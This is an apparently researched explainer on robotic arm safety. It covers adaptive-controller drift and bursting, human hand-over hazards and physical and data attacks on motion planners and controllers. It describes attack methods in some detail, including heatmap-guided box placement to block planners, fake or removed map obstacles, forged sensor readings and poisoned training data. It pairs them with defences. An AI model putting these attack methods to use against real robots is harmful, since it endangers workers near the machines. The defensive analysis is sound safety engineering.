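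Tsakalis (1997), in *Bursting Scenaria in Adaptive Algorithms*, proves that arbitrarily small disturbances can make a wide class of estimators burst when nothing guarantees sufficient excitation. The size of the worst burst depends on the range of parameter values the controller allows and on the size of the signals in Y, and it does not shrink to zero with the disturbance. In the single-joint example, a tiny error can move the mass and offset estimates far apart while the link is still, and the full error appears when the link swings. Tsakalis constructs his disturbances to do the most damage, so the proof does not establish how often bursts happen by accident. An adversary could choose such disturbances deliberately.

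### Rohrs' counterexample

Rohrs (1982), in *Adaptive Control in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, a doctoral thesis at MIT, concluded that engineers could use none of the algorithms he had studied with confidence, because "instability will set in with a high probability." Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, later published the example that became famous. The controller assumes a first-order system, 2/(p + 1), where p stands for the rate of change d/dt. The simulated system is

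2/(p + 1) × 229/(p² + 30p + 229).

The second factor represents fast behaviour that the designer left out. It is heavily damped and has little effect on slow motions.

The controller computes its command as k_y y + k_r r, where y is the output and r is the reference, and it adapts both gains. k_y starts at −0.65 and k_r at 1.14. If the gains were fixed, the loop would remain stable until k_y fell below about −17, so the starting value leaves a wide margin. Without the second factor, the loop would be stable for every negative k_y.

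| Reference | Disturbance added to the output | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 + 1.85 sin 16.1t | none | unstable |
| 0.3 + 2.0 sin 8t | none | no instability observed |
| 2.0 | 0.5 sin 16.1t | unstable |
| 2.0 | 0.5 sin 8t | k_y drifts, then unstable |
| 0 | constant 3.0 | k_y drifts, then unstable |

At 16.1 radians per second, the system lags by half a cycle, so a correction arrives with the wrong sign and reinforces the oscillation it should reduce. Meanwhile, adaptation keeps raising the gain. At 8 radians per second, the disturbance destabilizes the loop more slowly. It appears in both the error and the measured signal, so their product has a steady part, just as n² does with sensor noise. The output seemed to settle into a regular oscillation while k_y drifted, and the loop became unstable within 560 seconds.

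Rohrs and colleagues found that drift occurred however small the disturbance was. A disturbance half as large takes four times as long to destabilise the system. Low-pass filters did not solve the problem.

The result caused what Dobrokhodov, Kaminer and colleagues (2011), in *Experimental Validation of L1 Adaptive Control*, call an "ideological controversy." In a commentary printed with the 1985 paper, Åström thanked Rohrs for challenging "the adaptive establishment" but offered a different explanation. A constant reference supplies enough information to determine one parameter, and the controller was adapting two. For the output to equal a constant reference, the gains only need to satisfy

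k_r = 0.5 − k_y.

The starting gains lie almost exactly on this line. Disturbances can push them along it until k_y passes −17, while the output stays correct on average. To prevent this, Åström recommends using a reference that contains a slow sinusoid large enough to outweigh the disturbances. When the task does not allow one, he recommends monitoring the excitation and switching adaptation off when it is too low, so that the controller does not fit a model to bad data.

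Rohrs and colleagues agreed that excitation can help, but warned that the margin it provides may be extremely small and that high-frequency excitation can itself destabilise the system. The two sides differed less about what happens than about whether it is a reason to reject the method. Åström's account is more useful to an engineer because it gives a condition to check while the arm runs.

Anderson (2005), in *Failures of Adaptive Control Theory and their Resolution*, describes Rohrs' counterexample as an attempt to disqualify all adaptive control, yet he considers practitioners' distrust warranted. He adds that a model identified under one controller may be valid only for a limited range of other controllers. In Rohrs' system, for example, the first-order model works well when k_y is −0.65 but is badly wrong at −17. An algorithm that relies on the model at both settings can make the system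 unstable as it adapts.

### The X-15 crash

The best-known accident involving an adaptive controller happened on 15 November 1967, when an X-15 research aircraft broke apart and its pilot died. Its MH-96 controller raised its feedback gains as far as it could and lowered them when oscillations at around half a cycle per second exceeded a threshold. It did not estimate masses or other physical constants. Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky note in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program* that pilots generally rated this aircraft as good as or better than the two X-15s with fixed gains.

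Dydek and colleagues reconstructed the crash from radio conversations because no flight recordings were available. An electrical disturbance at about 26 kilometres slightly degraded control. By the time the aircraft reached its peak of about 81 kilometres, its heading had drifted 15 degrees to the right. It then entered a spin at five times the speed of sound. The pilot recovered from the spin into an upside-down dive, but the adaptive controller began a limit cycle, a self-sustaining oscillation, which prevented further recovery. The aircraft broke up at about 20 kilometres.

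Dydek and colleagues then simulated the flight, representing the electrical disturbance as an 80 percent loss of effectiveness in one control surface. The simulation reproduced the drift in heading, the spin and the limit cycle, but not the excessive wing-rocking before the drift or the pilot's recovery from the spin. They concluded that the sudden loss had changed the aircraft too much for the controller to compensate by adjusting its gains. This is a plausible cause, but the 80 percent loss is an assumption.

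A modern adaptive controller completed the same simulated manoeuvre. Dydek and colleagues also write that it would have flown all of the roughly 200 X-15 flights safely, but a reconstruction of one accident is limited evidence for so broad a claim. Unlike the X-15, a robotic arm can usually brake to a halt when its controller oscillates.

### What the repairs cost

Most repairs stop the update law from accumulating small errors without limit. The simplest is a dead zone, which stops adaptation whenever the error is smaller than the expected noise. The engineer must know the size of the noise, and errors below the threshold remain uncorrected. Tsakalis shows that a dead zone does not protect against bursts when the true parameters change slowly during uninformative motion, because the estimator receives no signal that they have changed.

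Leakage, also called σ-modification, continually pulls the estimates towards a prior value, often zero:

dθ̂/dt = −Γ(Yᵀs + σθ̂).

This stops unlimited drift but makes the controller forget what it has learned correctly. For one joint holding a part of mass m still, the estimate settles at

m̂ = mY²/(Y² + Kσ).

If the leakage setting makes the mass estimate a tenth too low when the link is horizontal, the estimate will be about 31 percent too low in a posture where Y is half as large. For a 1.5-kilogram part, the shortfall grows from 150 to 460 grams. An arm that waits with its link nearly vertical can therefore lose most of its load estimate and sag when it lifts the part again. A variant called e-modification scales the leakage with the size of the error, so the estimate decays less when the arm tracks well.

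Projection keeps each estimate within preset limits, such as 0 to 3 kilograms for a payload. Narrower limits reduce the largest possible burst, but the controller then cannot fully compensate for a part heavier than the upper limit. *Desired Impedance Allocation for Robotic Systems* (2025) uses a "natural" adaptation law that needs no such limits and keeps every estimate physically possible, so an estimated mass cannot be negative, though it can still be wrong.

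Normalisation divides the update by a quantity such as 1 + |Y|², so large signals do not cause sharp changes in the estimates. It also slows learning during fast motion, when correct estimates matter most. Åström's example burst even with a normalised update. A smaller Γ slows adaptation, which delays drift but makes an arm sag for longer after it picks something up. Tsakalis cites work showing that slow gradient updates can burst too. To handle saturation, Dydek and colleagues calculate how much of the error comes from the motors' limits and adapt only to the rest. This requires knowing those limits.

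Another option is to adapt only when conditions change. *Time-delay Control Using a New Nonlinear Adaptive Law for Cable-Driven Robots* (2026) describes a controller that raises its gain during events such as a reversal of motion and suppresses gain changes during smooth tracking, where needless changes can worsen chattering, a rapid switching of the motor command.

Dobrokhodov and colleagues rebuilt Rohrs' example on a small drone by adding artificial unmodelled behaviour to its turning response. Several classic modifications restored stability, but the group judges that they weaken adaptation to varying degrees and cannot always prevent drift. They prefer L1 adaptive control, which estimates quickly but filters the command so that rapid changes in the estimates do not reach the motors. As a result, it cannot cancel disturbances that change faster than the filter allows. The group includes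 Hovakimyan and Cao, who developed L1 control, and Valavani, who had worked on the original example.

### When the load is a person

Recent experiments show that ordinary payloads still cause problems for adaptive arms. *Unified Disturbance Aware Safe Kinematic Control for Closed-Architecture Robots* (2025) reports tests of an arm carrying loads of 1, 1.5 and 2 kilograms, with each test run five times. The tracking error varied significantly with the load under a learning-based adaptive controller, but not under the paper's own disturbance-compensating method. Five runs could be too few to detect a small difference. The comparison also leaves out the first five seconds, when estimates of a new load are likely to be least accurate.

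A sudden load is harder for an adaptive controller to handle than a heavy one. *Derivative-Free Generalized Multivariable Super-Twisting Control for Constrained Euler-Lagrange Systems* (2026) tested a Franka Research 3 arm with payloads up to 1 kilogram. The controller's adaptive gain handled a smoothly applied load, but when a slack cable pulled taut and transferred the load almost instantly, the change exceeded any limit the theory could assume. A worker who grabs the gripper can produce a similar jolt.

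People also exert forces that resemble weight. Someone who leans on the gripper with 10 newtons adds the equivalent of a one-kilogram payload. If the controller learns that false mass, the arm pushes upwards with 10 newtons when the person lets go. A hand-over causes a similar error. Once the receiver takes a 1.5-kilogram part, the controller still compensates for its weight and pushes the empty gripper upwards with about 15 newtons. At a stiffness of 300 newtons per metre, this raises the gripper by 49 millimetres, possibly towards the receiver's face, until the mass estimate falls, which takes longer if the controller adapts slowly.

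A controller that adapts its stiffness can add energy while a person is trapped. Suppose it raises stiffness by 500 newtons per metre each second while the gripper is off target, and a trapped worker's arm holds the gripper five centimetres away. Starting from 300 newtons per metre, the force grows from 15 to 65 newtons in two seconds, and the energy in the virtual spring, ½Kx², grows from 0.4 to 1.6 joules. If the worker then slips free, a robot arm with a moving mass of 5 kilograms and no damping would spring back at up to 0.8 metres per second, about twice the speed it would reach at the original stiffness. Damping would reduce this speed, but not the energy stored while the worker was trapped.

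*Multimodal Interaction Estimation for Contact-Aware Adaptive Impedance Control* (2026) describes a controller that separates the force of a load from that of a contact and adapts to each differently. In tests, people pushed a Franka arm carrying unknown loads. A fixed stiff controller tracked well but did not yield, and a fixed soft one yielded but recovered slowly and drifted out of position. The adaptive controller yielded during contact and returned accurately afterwards. The controller's safety depends on classifying the force correctly, which is difficult when a worker's hand pushes straight down on the part.

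Newer systems use the same kind of update law. *APEX* (2026) uses one to correct how commercial arms carry out commands from learned policies, which are neural networks that turn sensor input into motion. It estimates the arms' undisclosed response parameters from feedback while they move. Its stability theorem assumes that the disturbance is bounded.

In a hand-over or a shared lift, the person adapts too. Suppose a worker and an arm are carrying a board whose height is wrong by e. At each step the arm corrects a fraction a of the error and the person a fraction b, without allowing for the other's correction. The next error is

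e_next = (1 − a − b)e.

If only one partner corrected the error, a fraction of 1 would remove it in one step. If both partners correct by that fraction at once, a board four centimetres too low becomes four centimetres too high, then four too low again. When the two fractions add up to more than 2, the swings grow, even if each partner would be stable alone. Real people learn and tense their muscles in less regular ways, and the pushes in the Franka experiment did not test such learning.

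An arm that corrects only a small fraction of the error at each step leaves more room for the person's reactions, but the person then does most of the correcting. Engineers can also freeze the arm's payload estimate while both partners hold the part. The controller then needs another signal, such as the gripper opening, to remove the part's weight from its calculation at release.

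## How can someone defeat a planner by changing only the robot's surroundings?

A trajectory planner computes a motion from the arm's current posture, the goal and a map of the obstacles. Anyone who puts a box on the bench changes that map, without needing a password or a network connection. The planner treats the box like any other obstacle because the map doesn't record why an object is there. An adversary can therefore arrange objects to create the narrow passages, local minima and hidden regions that arise by accident in a crowded workspace.

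### Obstacles in the cost function

Vemprala and Kapoor (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks on Optimization based Planners*, applied this idea to optimisation-based planners. The weighted sum of penalties that such a planner minimises can be written as

w_d J_d(x) + w_c J_c(x, a),

where x is the trajectory, J_d scores qualities such as smoothness, J_c penalises closeness to obstacles, and a lists the obstacles' positions. The planner chooses x, but an adversary who can move an obstacle chooses part of a.

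The adversary's aim is to make this sum hard to minimise. The Hessian, a matrix of second derivatives, describes how the sum curves near its minimum. Its condition number is the largest eigenvalue divided by the smallest:

κ = λ_max/λ_min.

When κ is large, the cost has the shape of a long, narrow valley. The optimiser must take small steps because the sides are steep, and it needs many of them because the floor is nearly flat. Simple gradient descent on a quadratic cost needs about 23 steps to reduce the error to one percent when κ is 10, and about 2,300 when κ is 1,000, so a planner with a time limit may not finish.

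An outsider can't see the cost function, so Vemprala and Kapoor replaced κ with the angle by which the target turned away from its normal course. They tested the attack in simulation on two planners designed for drones. An adversarial drone kept moving to positions likely to cause large deviations while the target replanned. In a map crowded with fixed obstacles, one planner reached its goal in 98 of 100 trials without the adversary and in 10 with it. In the other 90 trials, the target hit a fixed obstacle, never the adversary. An obstacle moving in a random straight line left the success rate at 90 percent, so the failures came from where the adversary moved. Penalizing collisions more heavily raised the success rate under attack from 10 to 53 percent.

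This is weaker evidence for robotic arms because the simulated target moved at constant speed, whereas an arm can stop. Both drones also knew the whole map and each other's position. The condition number rose sharply at times during the attacks, but the adversary could also trap the target between obstacles, so ill-conditioning may not explain every crash. The optimisers in these planners estimate the curvature as they run, which makes them less sensitive to a large condition number than gradient descent.

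An attacker can use obstacles to steer a robot as well as to confuse it. *Intelligent Physical Attack Against Mobile Robots With Obstacle-Avoidance* (2019) describes an attacking robot that learns how another robot avoids obstacles, then poses as an obstacle to drive that robot into a trap.

### Blocked routes and blind spots

Later attacks used objects that stay where the adversary puts them. Wu, Pierazzi and colleagues described two kinds in *Characterizing Physical Adversarial Attacks on Robot Motion Planners* (2024), summarised in *RAI and Robotics*, the publication list of the Civic and Responsible AI research group. A planner-failure attack rearranges the surroundings so that the planner finds no solution. A blindspot attack exploits gaps in the camera's view, so that the planner returns a motion that passes its collision check but hits something the camera missed. On problems from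 an existing benchmark tool, small changes to the scene caused planner failures 95 percent of the time and collisions 90 percent of the time.

The blindspot attack is the more dangerous of the two because the arm moves. A carton near the camera can hide a worker's hand, as the robot's own forearm can, and an adversary can place the carton so that the strip it hides covers the arm's usual route.

If the planner treats unseen space as occupied, the arm stays out of the strip hidden behind the carton. But the carton then blocks far more space than it fills, which makes it easier for an attacker to make the planner fail.

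### Five small boxes

*Occluding the Solution Space* (Tang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) presents a planner-failure attack that needs less access to the target planner than Wu and colleagues' method. The earlier method queried the planner repeatedly to find good obstacle positions, and it tried to keep the gripper from reaching one exact pose. Real grasps usually succeed from many poses, so the newer attack has to block every route to a whole region of acceptable poses.

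Under its threat model, the adversary knows the arm's dimensions, joint layout and task, and can see the scene, but cannot query the planner. They may add a limited number of boxes with 5-centimetre sides. No box may be centred within 10 centimetres of the arm's starting posture or the goal region, so they cannot simply bury the target.

The attack begins with a heatmap of the space the arm uses. The software divides the surroundings into two-centimetre cubes and samples 15,000 collision-free postures. Each posture adds a weight to every cube that the arm would occupy:

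w = m/(m + 0.01) × min(d/d_safe, 1), with m = √det(JJᵀ).

Here J is the Jacobian, m is the manipulability, which falls to zero at a singularity, d is the distance to the nearest fixed object, and d_safe is a safety margin. Postures with plenty of room and easy movement in all directions get the most weight, because planners tend to favour them.

The software then places the boxes one at a time within a corridor of 30 centimetres' radius between start and goal, each time greedily choosing the position that covers the most heat not yet covered. If the only limit is the number of boxes, this covers at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 percent, of the most heat that any choice could cover. Covering this much heat does not guarantee that a planner will fail.

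Computing the heatmap took about 21 minutes and placing the boxes took 1.3 seconds, while the query-based method needed at least 20 minutes for every new task. Tang and colleagues describe the heatmap as reusable across scenes, but a different bench layout could make it less accurate because the sampled postures and their weights depend on the fixed objects around the arm.

Small boxes can block so much because an arm is thick. The centre line of a forearm 10 centimetres thick has to stay at least five centimetres from any box. Each five-centimetre box therefore keeps the centre line out of a region about 20 times the box's volume, and the forearm cannot fit between two boxes less than 10 centimetres apart.

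Tang and colleagues tested the attack on a simulated seven-joint Franka Panda with three sampling-based planners: RRT, PRM* (a roadmap planner that keeps improving its route) and BKPIECE (a tree planner that favours less explored regions). They tested each planner in three tabletop scenes, giving nine combinations. They ran 500 trials for each combination, placement method and number of boxes, with a single five-second attempt per trial.

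| How the boxes were placed | Success with 1 box | With 3 boxes | With 5 boxes | Average number needed for zero success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 75–98% | 75–99% | 73–99% | 39–93 |
| By querying a planner | 66–99% | 53–86% | 40–75% | 9–18 |
| From the heatmap | 62–83% | 22–65% | 0% | 4.1–4.9 |

The ranges cover the nine combinations. Adding as many as five random boxes made little difference, which suggests that the planners would have failed some of these tasks anyway, although Tang and colleagues give no success rate for scenes without added boxes. Small differences in the last column also mean little, because in one combination the heatmap attack needed an average of 4.3 boxes to cut success to 20 percent but 4.2 to cut it to zero.

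### Is there really no way through?

With five boxes, three planners found no route within five seconds. Tang and colleagues call this "complete occlusion," but a sampling-based planner can't prove that no route exists. No successes in 500 trials is consistent with a true success rate as high as about 0.6 percent, at 95 percent confidence. At that rate, a planner that restarted every five seconds would take about 14 minutes on average to find a route.

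On a production line, that has the same effect as a blocked path. The difference matters more for the claim that the attack works against any planner. The experiment did not include optimisation-based planners such as CHOMP or TrajOpt, or test a longer time limit. A route might also have existed from a different starting posture.

The planning times are inconclusive. PRM* used nearly the full five seconds even with random boxes, because it keeps improving a route after finding one. The averages for the other planners are hard to reconcile with the stated method, which records every failure as five seconds. With three boxes in the first scene, 68 percent of the RRT trials failed, so the average should have been at least 3.4 seconds, but the reported average is 3.2. Some trials may have ended early for another reason.

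Tang and colleagues also tried the attack on a real arm, a Rokae xMatePro7 with a depth camera. They computed the box positions from the scene captured by the robot's own camera, then mounted real boxes there. With one box, the planner could still find a route, though a narrower one. With three and five boxes, it consistently failed to find a route within the time limit, and the arm safely aborted the task. They don't report the number of trials, so the test shows that the attack can work on a real arm but gives no success rate.

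The boxes in this experiment were rigidly mounted. If the heatmap shows a box position in mid-air, a real adversary would need a stand or bracket to hold the box there. Someone who can install five boxes beside an arm could probably also press the emergency stop, but boxes on a bench can pass for clutter, so the operator may blame the planner instead.

### When a blocked arm becomes dangerous

An attack that only keeps a system from doing its job is called denial of service. The aborted task on the Rokae arm is an example, and nobody was at risk from the arm's motion. A stop can still lead to harm if someone enters the workspace to look for the fault, especially if the arm restarts by itself when that person removes a box.

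Sudden stops are another risk. UCI News (2022) reports that boxes, bicycles, bins and traffic cones at the roadside could make a driverless car stop suddenly. A robotic arm that stops as sharply can lose its grip on a heavy part.

Plans that still succeed under attack are a more direct danger. Across all nine combinations, their clearance was 36 to 81 percent lower with three boxes placed from the heatmap than with three placed at random. Tang and colleagues measured clearance in configuration space, as an estimate of how far the joints could stray before a collision. For RRT in the first scene, it fell from 0.031 with the random boxes to 0.008 with the heatmap boxes, presumably in radians. If only the shoulder strayed, those clearances would let a gripper 80 centimetres away move about 25 and 6 millimetres, respectively. A one-degree tracking error at the shoulder, which moves the gripper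 14 millimetres, would therefore be within the clearance for the random boxes but exceed it for the heatmap boxes.

The arm also came closer to singular postures, though this effect was smaller. The lowest manipulability along the successful plans fell by 5 to 30 percent in eight of the nine combinations and rose slightly in the other. If a 30 percent loss affected only one direction of motion, the joints would have to turn about 1.4 times as fast to move the gripper at the same speed in that direction. That increase is far smaller than the burst of joint speed from a nearly straight elbow, but it leaves less margin below the joint-speed limits.

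The boxes in these tests were meant to stop the arm. An adversary who wanted to hurt someone might instead use fewer boxes and leave open one route that passes close to a worker. Tang and colleagues did not measure how often an arm following the remaining plans would touch anything, so the size of this danger is unknown.

They did observe contact when learned policies controlled the arm. They tested the boxes on OpenVLA and π0.5, two vision-language-action (VLA) policies, which turn camera images and language instructions into motion.

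| Policy | Placement | 1 box | 3 boxes | 5 boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | random | 45.6% | 43.6% | 43.2% |
| OpenVLA | heatmap | 34.0% | 0% | 0% |
| π0.5 | random | 58.6% | 58.4% | 52.2% |
| π0.5 | heatmap | 47.4% | 14.2% | 0% |

These figures are success rates. The policies had trouble even with randomly placed boxes, and again there is no figure for scenes without boxes. The boxes' positions clearly mattered, because the policies succeeded much more often when the same number of boxes were placed at random. Unfamiliar objects in the picture might still disturb a policy wherever they are.

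The learned policies also failed differently from the classical planners. When a classical planner failed, it usually reported that it had found no route. Under a learned policy, the arm often slowed near a box, drifted into it, and then oscillated or got stuck. The same boxes can therefore cause a harmless abort with a classical planner and a collision with a learned policy.

### Obstacles that exist only in the map

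An adversary can also alter the robot's map without touching its physical surroundings. In *Exploring Adversarial Obstacle Attacks in Search-based Path Planning for Autonomous Mobile Robots* (Szvoren, Liu and colleagues, 2025), malicious software added one false obstacle to a mobile robot's map. The software tried positions along the planned route and chose the one that forced the longest detour. Simulated trips through a warehouse took 36 percent longer on average.

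Removing or shifting a real obstacle in the planner's map is more dangerous. Sadeghi, Lord and colleagues (2023), in *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors*, searched for small perception errors that would make simulated self-driving cars crash. Their algorithm first found a vehicle whose disappearance from the car's map caused a collision. It then restored as many detections as it could, often slightly out of place, while still making the car crash.

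In one left turn, a single missed detection out of 390, together with position errors averaging six centimetres, was enough to defeat the planner, even though the perception score was 0.98 out of 1. Most of the harmful errors scored better than 99 percent of a real detector's results on a standard set of driving scenes. The score averages over the whole drive, but the harmful errors occurred mainly when the cars were close together. A robotic arm's camera could likewise have an excellent average score and still misjudge the position of a person's hand during a hand-over.

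The planners had avoided collisions in a test with 100 random samples of typical errors in each scenario. When Sadeghi and colleagues slightly altered the harmful errors at random, most of the collisions disappeared. Harmful combinations of errors may therefore be rare in normal use, although the researchers stress that nobody can calculate their total probability. To use them deliberately, an adversary would need precise control over what the planner perceives from moment to moment. That control is much easier to get by accessing the camera's data than by placing a box on a bench.

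An attacker can use an object in the room to mislead a robot's perception software. Jia, Poskitt and colleagues (2022) examine this risk in *Physical Adversarial Attack on a Robotic Arm* for cobots that use neural networks to detect objects. Xiong and Jagannathan (2024) warn in *Manipulating Neural Path Planners via Slight Perturbations* that neural path planners can also carry hidden behaviour that sends a robot to the wrong place.

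One defence is to compare sensors. Banfi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Path Planning under Malicious Injections and Removals of Perceived Obstacles*, suggest that if only one of two equally trusted sensors detects an obstacle, the planner can give it a 50 percent chance of being real. The planner then accepts a route only if its total probability of collision stays below a chosen limit. For a route through several independent doubtful obstacles, that probability is

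p = 1 − Π(1 − pᵢ),

so two obstacles that are each 50 percent likely to exist give a 75 percent chance of collision.

This method keeps fake obstacles from trapping a mobile robot, which may have no route left if it treats every obstacle as real. But in one simulated scene, the robot could reach its goal only if its operator accepted a collision probability above 15 percent. That is far too high if the doubtful obstacle may be a person. An arm working near people should treat every such obstacle as real and stop if no route remains. Banfi and colleagues also found their software too slow for real-time use, with average planning times of about 20 seconds to two minutes.

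### Stopping safely and checking the scene

The Rokae arm aborted when its planner exceeded a five-second time limit. Aborting is the right basic response to a planner-failure attack, but five seconds is far too long for an arm already moving near people. Engineers can instead require each plan to end with a stop in a posture the planner has already checked. If the next plan doesn't arrive in time, the arm completes that stop. It should then wait for someone outside the workspace to restart it, even if the obstacle disappears.

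A time limit does not protect against a poor plan that the planner finds quickly, so engineers can also set minimum values for clearance and manipulability and have the arm refuse any plan below them. The minimum clearance has to exceed the combined tracking and camera error. Stricter thresholds make denial of service easier, because an adversary may then need only two or three boxes to stop the arm. Near people, refusing poor plans is usually worth that risk. But these thresholds can't stop a blindspot attack, since the planner calculates clearance from a map that leaves out the hidden object.

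Checking the scene for changes can catch both kinds of attack. Before work starts, software can compare a new depth scan with an approved layout and flag any object that has appeared or any part of the bench that the camera can no longer see. This works well at a bench where little changes, but if parts and cartons come and go all day, it would raise constant alarms unless engineers limit it to the places that matter most. The approved layout also shouldn't update automatically, because an adversary could then move a carton a centimetre a day without triggering the check.

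When a planner fails, the operator needs to know which object caused the failure. Civic and Responsible AI also lists a method by Liu and Brandão (2024) that identifies the objects behind a failure and calculates where they would have to be moved for the planner to succeed. If one of them is a box that nobody remembers putting there, the operator has reason to suspect that someone placed it deliberately.

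Tang and colleagues suggest using their attack as a diagnostic tool. An engineer can run it on a planned workcell and count how many boxes it takes to stop the arm. If one or two are enough, moving a shelf or the pick-up point may open another route. That route would also help when someone leaves a toolbox on the bench.

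## How can an adversary turn adaptation against the arm?

An attack on an adaptive controller can affect the arm even after the attack ends, unlike a box that blocks a planner only until someone removes it. The controller changes its own parameters in response to errors and keeps the changes, so anyone who can influence those errors can influence how the arm behaves later. They might push the arm, alter the records it learns from, or make the touch sensors in its gripper give false readings.

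Adaptive controllers can drift and burst without an attacker, but an adversary can also choose the size and timing of each error. Average performance is then a poor guide to safety, so engineers need to know how large the worst error can be.

### The cost of not knowing

Ho (2026), in *Consistent Model Chasing Is Minimax Optimal*, calculates this worst case exactly for a very simple system:

x(t+1) = a·x(t) + u(t) + w(t).

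Here x is the error the controller is meant to keep at zero, u is its command, and w is a disturbance the adversary chooses between −1 and 1. The constant a determines how an error grows or shrinks by itself. The controller's only information about a is that it lies between −Δ and Δ. The error starts at zero, and the controller measures it exactly and can apply a command of any size.

If a were known, the controller could apply u = −a·x, and the error would never exceed 1. With a fixed guess k in place of a, the next error is (a − k)x + w, which stays bounded for every possible a only when Δ is less than 1. With more uncertainty, the controller has to learn. Ho proves that the smallest peak error any controller can guarantee is 1 + Δ.

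Suppose Δ = 3. The adversary first pushes with w = 1, which moves x from 0 to 1. Because x was 0 before the push, a·x was 0 too, so a could still be any value from −3 to 3. The best controller assumes the midpoint, 0, and applies no command. If a is 3 and the adversary pushes with 1 again, x jumps to 3 × 1 + 1 = 4. No smaller a could produce that jump with a push of at most 1, so a must be 3. The controller now applies u = −3x, and the error stays between −1 and 1 from then on.

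No other command at x = 1 would have given a better guarantee. A negative command helps if a is 3 but makes the error larger if a is −3, and a positive command does the reverse. The controller cannot yet distinguish these cases, so the worst-case error is at least 4 with any command.

Ho's proof that the peak need not exceed 1 + Δ relies on larger errors giving more information about a, since each step narrows a to a window of width 2/|x|. The controller keeps the interval of values that fit all the data and assumes a is the midpoint. If the interval has length L, the next error is at most L|x|/2 + 1, and Ho shows that L|x| never exceeds 2Δ. For example, if a is 2 instead of 3, the second push moves x only to 3. The interval then runs from 2 to 3, its midpoint is 2.5, and the next error is at most 0.5 × 3 + 1 = 2.5.

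For a range that is not centred on zero, the guaranteed peak is 1 plus half the range's width. If the engineer knows that a lies between 2 and 4, the peak is 2, even though every system in that range is unstable without control. This is a good reason to bound parameters, for example by presetting limits on a payload estimate, provided the true value lies within those bounds.

Ho's model has a single state, whereas a robotic arm has several joints, each with a position and a speed, and its motors have limited torque and respond with a delay. The peak of 4 therefore can't be converted to centimetres or newtons. Ho conjectures that with n states the peak grows roughly as Δⁿ, but the exact value is unknown.

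The theorem also assumes that a stays constant. If a can change at every step and Δ is at least 1, no controller can guarantee any finite peak. An arm's load changes whenever it picks up a part or someone grabs the gripper, though real loads don't change arbitrarily from one millisecond to the next. The same order of events probably applies to arms, where the controller learns how the system responds only after an error has already exposed someone to that response.

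### Why testing first can make things worse

In Ho's game, the test motions that help a controller identify its parameters raise the worst-case peak.

| Strategy when Δ = 3 | Worst-case peak |
|---|---|
| Assume the midpoint and never probe | 4 |
| Apply a test command of size 1 at the start | at least 7 |
| Test with commands larger than 1, then fix the gain | at least 7 |
| Test with commands of at most 1, then fix the gain | unlimited |
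| Always assume one end of the possible range | at least 11 |

If the controller applies a test command of 1 at the start, the adversary can push the same way and move x to 2. The controller still has no information about a, because x was zero before the test. If a is 3, another push of 1 takes x to 3 × 2 + 1 = 7.

A controller that commits early runs a test, fixes its estimate of a and stops learning. If its test commands are no larger than the disturbance limit, the adversary can cancel each one with an equal and opposite push. The error then stays at zero throughout the test, so the data contain no information about a. If the controller settles on 0 when a is really 3, repeated pushes of 1 drive the error to 1, 4, 13, 40 and beyond.

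These results apply to the largest error under the worst possible disturbance, so they don't refute Åström's advice to add a slow test signal when a controller faces ordinary disturbances. Ho's best controller can also leave a small error uncorrected. If Δ = 3, a = 1 and the adversary pushes once with 0.25, the resulting error is too small to rule out any value of a, so the controller never learns enough to remove it and the error stays at 0.25.

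Freezing adaptation commits the controller to its current estimate, so its safety depends on how well the true value is already known. In Ho's model, if the frozen estimate is within 0.5 of the true value, an error that starts within 2 stays within 2. Similarly, freezing an arm's payload estimate during a hand-over is reasonable if the arm has already lifted the part and settled. If the worker took hold before that, the arm may freeze a bad estimate. When the uncertainty is still large, slowing down or braking is usually safer, but Ho's model doesn't include that option.

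### Falsified records

Ho's adversary can push the system but cannot falsify its measurements. A single false reading can do more damage than the pushes. Suppose Δ = 3 and a is 0, so x returns to 0 by itself after the first push. A forged reading of 4 instead of 0 makes the controller estimate a as 3 and apply −12 to cancel an error that doesn't exist, which drives x to −12.

The next true reading shows that a must be close to 0, which contradicts the earlier conclusion. A controller that checks whether any value of a fits the whole record could detect the forgery, but only after the jolt.

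A rate limit on the estimate would reduce the controller's response. If the estimate can move by at most 1 per step, the controller applies −4 instead of −12. But the same limit slows correct learning. When a really is 3 and the adversary keeps pushing, the error climbs to 4, 9 and then 10 before the estimate catches up. Rate limits therefore suit an arm that can move slowly while it learns a new load.

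An attacker can also alter stored readings without touching the live ones. *Regret Bounds for LQ Adaptive Control Under Database Attacks* (Abbaszadeh Chekan and Langbort, 2020) studies a controller that keeps its past measurements in a separate database. Each measurement reaches both the controller and the database correctly. The attacker changes the stored copy later, when a controller with a short memory can no longer check it against the original.

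One adaptive controller is designed to minimise a running cost, xᵀQx + uᵀRu, which penalises both errors and effort. It fits a linear model to the stored data, finds a set of models that fit well enough, and acts on one whose predicted cost is close to the lowest. False data could make it apply bad commands that increase the errors, but fresh measurements might correct its model.

Abbaszadeh Chekan and Langbort found that an attack did lasting damage in a simulated system with one state. They measured regret, which is how much worse a controller performs in total than one that knows the true model. In 50 runs of 8,000 steps each, regret under attack appeared to grow in proportion to time. Without an attack, theory limits its growth to roughly the square root of time.

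Abbaszadeh Chekan and Langbort's remedy enlarges the set of acceptable models to allow for tampering, while keeping the parameters within preset bounds. The engineer has to know how far the attacker can change each record, and the extra margin can grow in proportion to the number of records. In the simulation, the corrected estimates stayed close to the true values. The paper describes the regret as linear in one place and sublinear in another, so it is unclear how much performance the remedy recovers. They did not test it on an arm.

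This kind of attack could distort an arm's payload estimate. If someone adds 10 newtons to half of the stored force readings, the average rises by 5 newtons and the estimated mass by about half a kilogram, even though the live reading is correct. A controller could detect the change by keeping a cryptographic digest of the database, a short code that changes if anyone alters a record. The digest takes little memory, but it can't detect readings that were already false when they entered the database.

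### A controller built from poisoned data

Some engineers compute a controller directly from a recorded experiment, without first modeling the system. In *Data Poisoning Attacks Can Systematically Destabilize Data-Driven Control Synthesis*, Digge, Vanelli and colleagues (2026) prove that an attacker who alters the recorded states can make every resulting linear state-feedback controller unstable on the real system. The attacker leaves the recorded commands unchanged and doesn't need to know the system or the design method. The attack works as long as the designer chooses a controller that looks stable on the false data.

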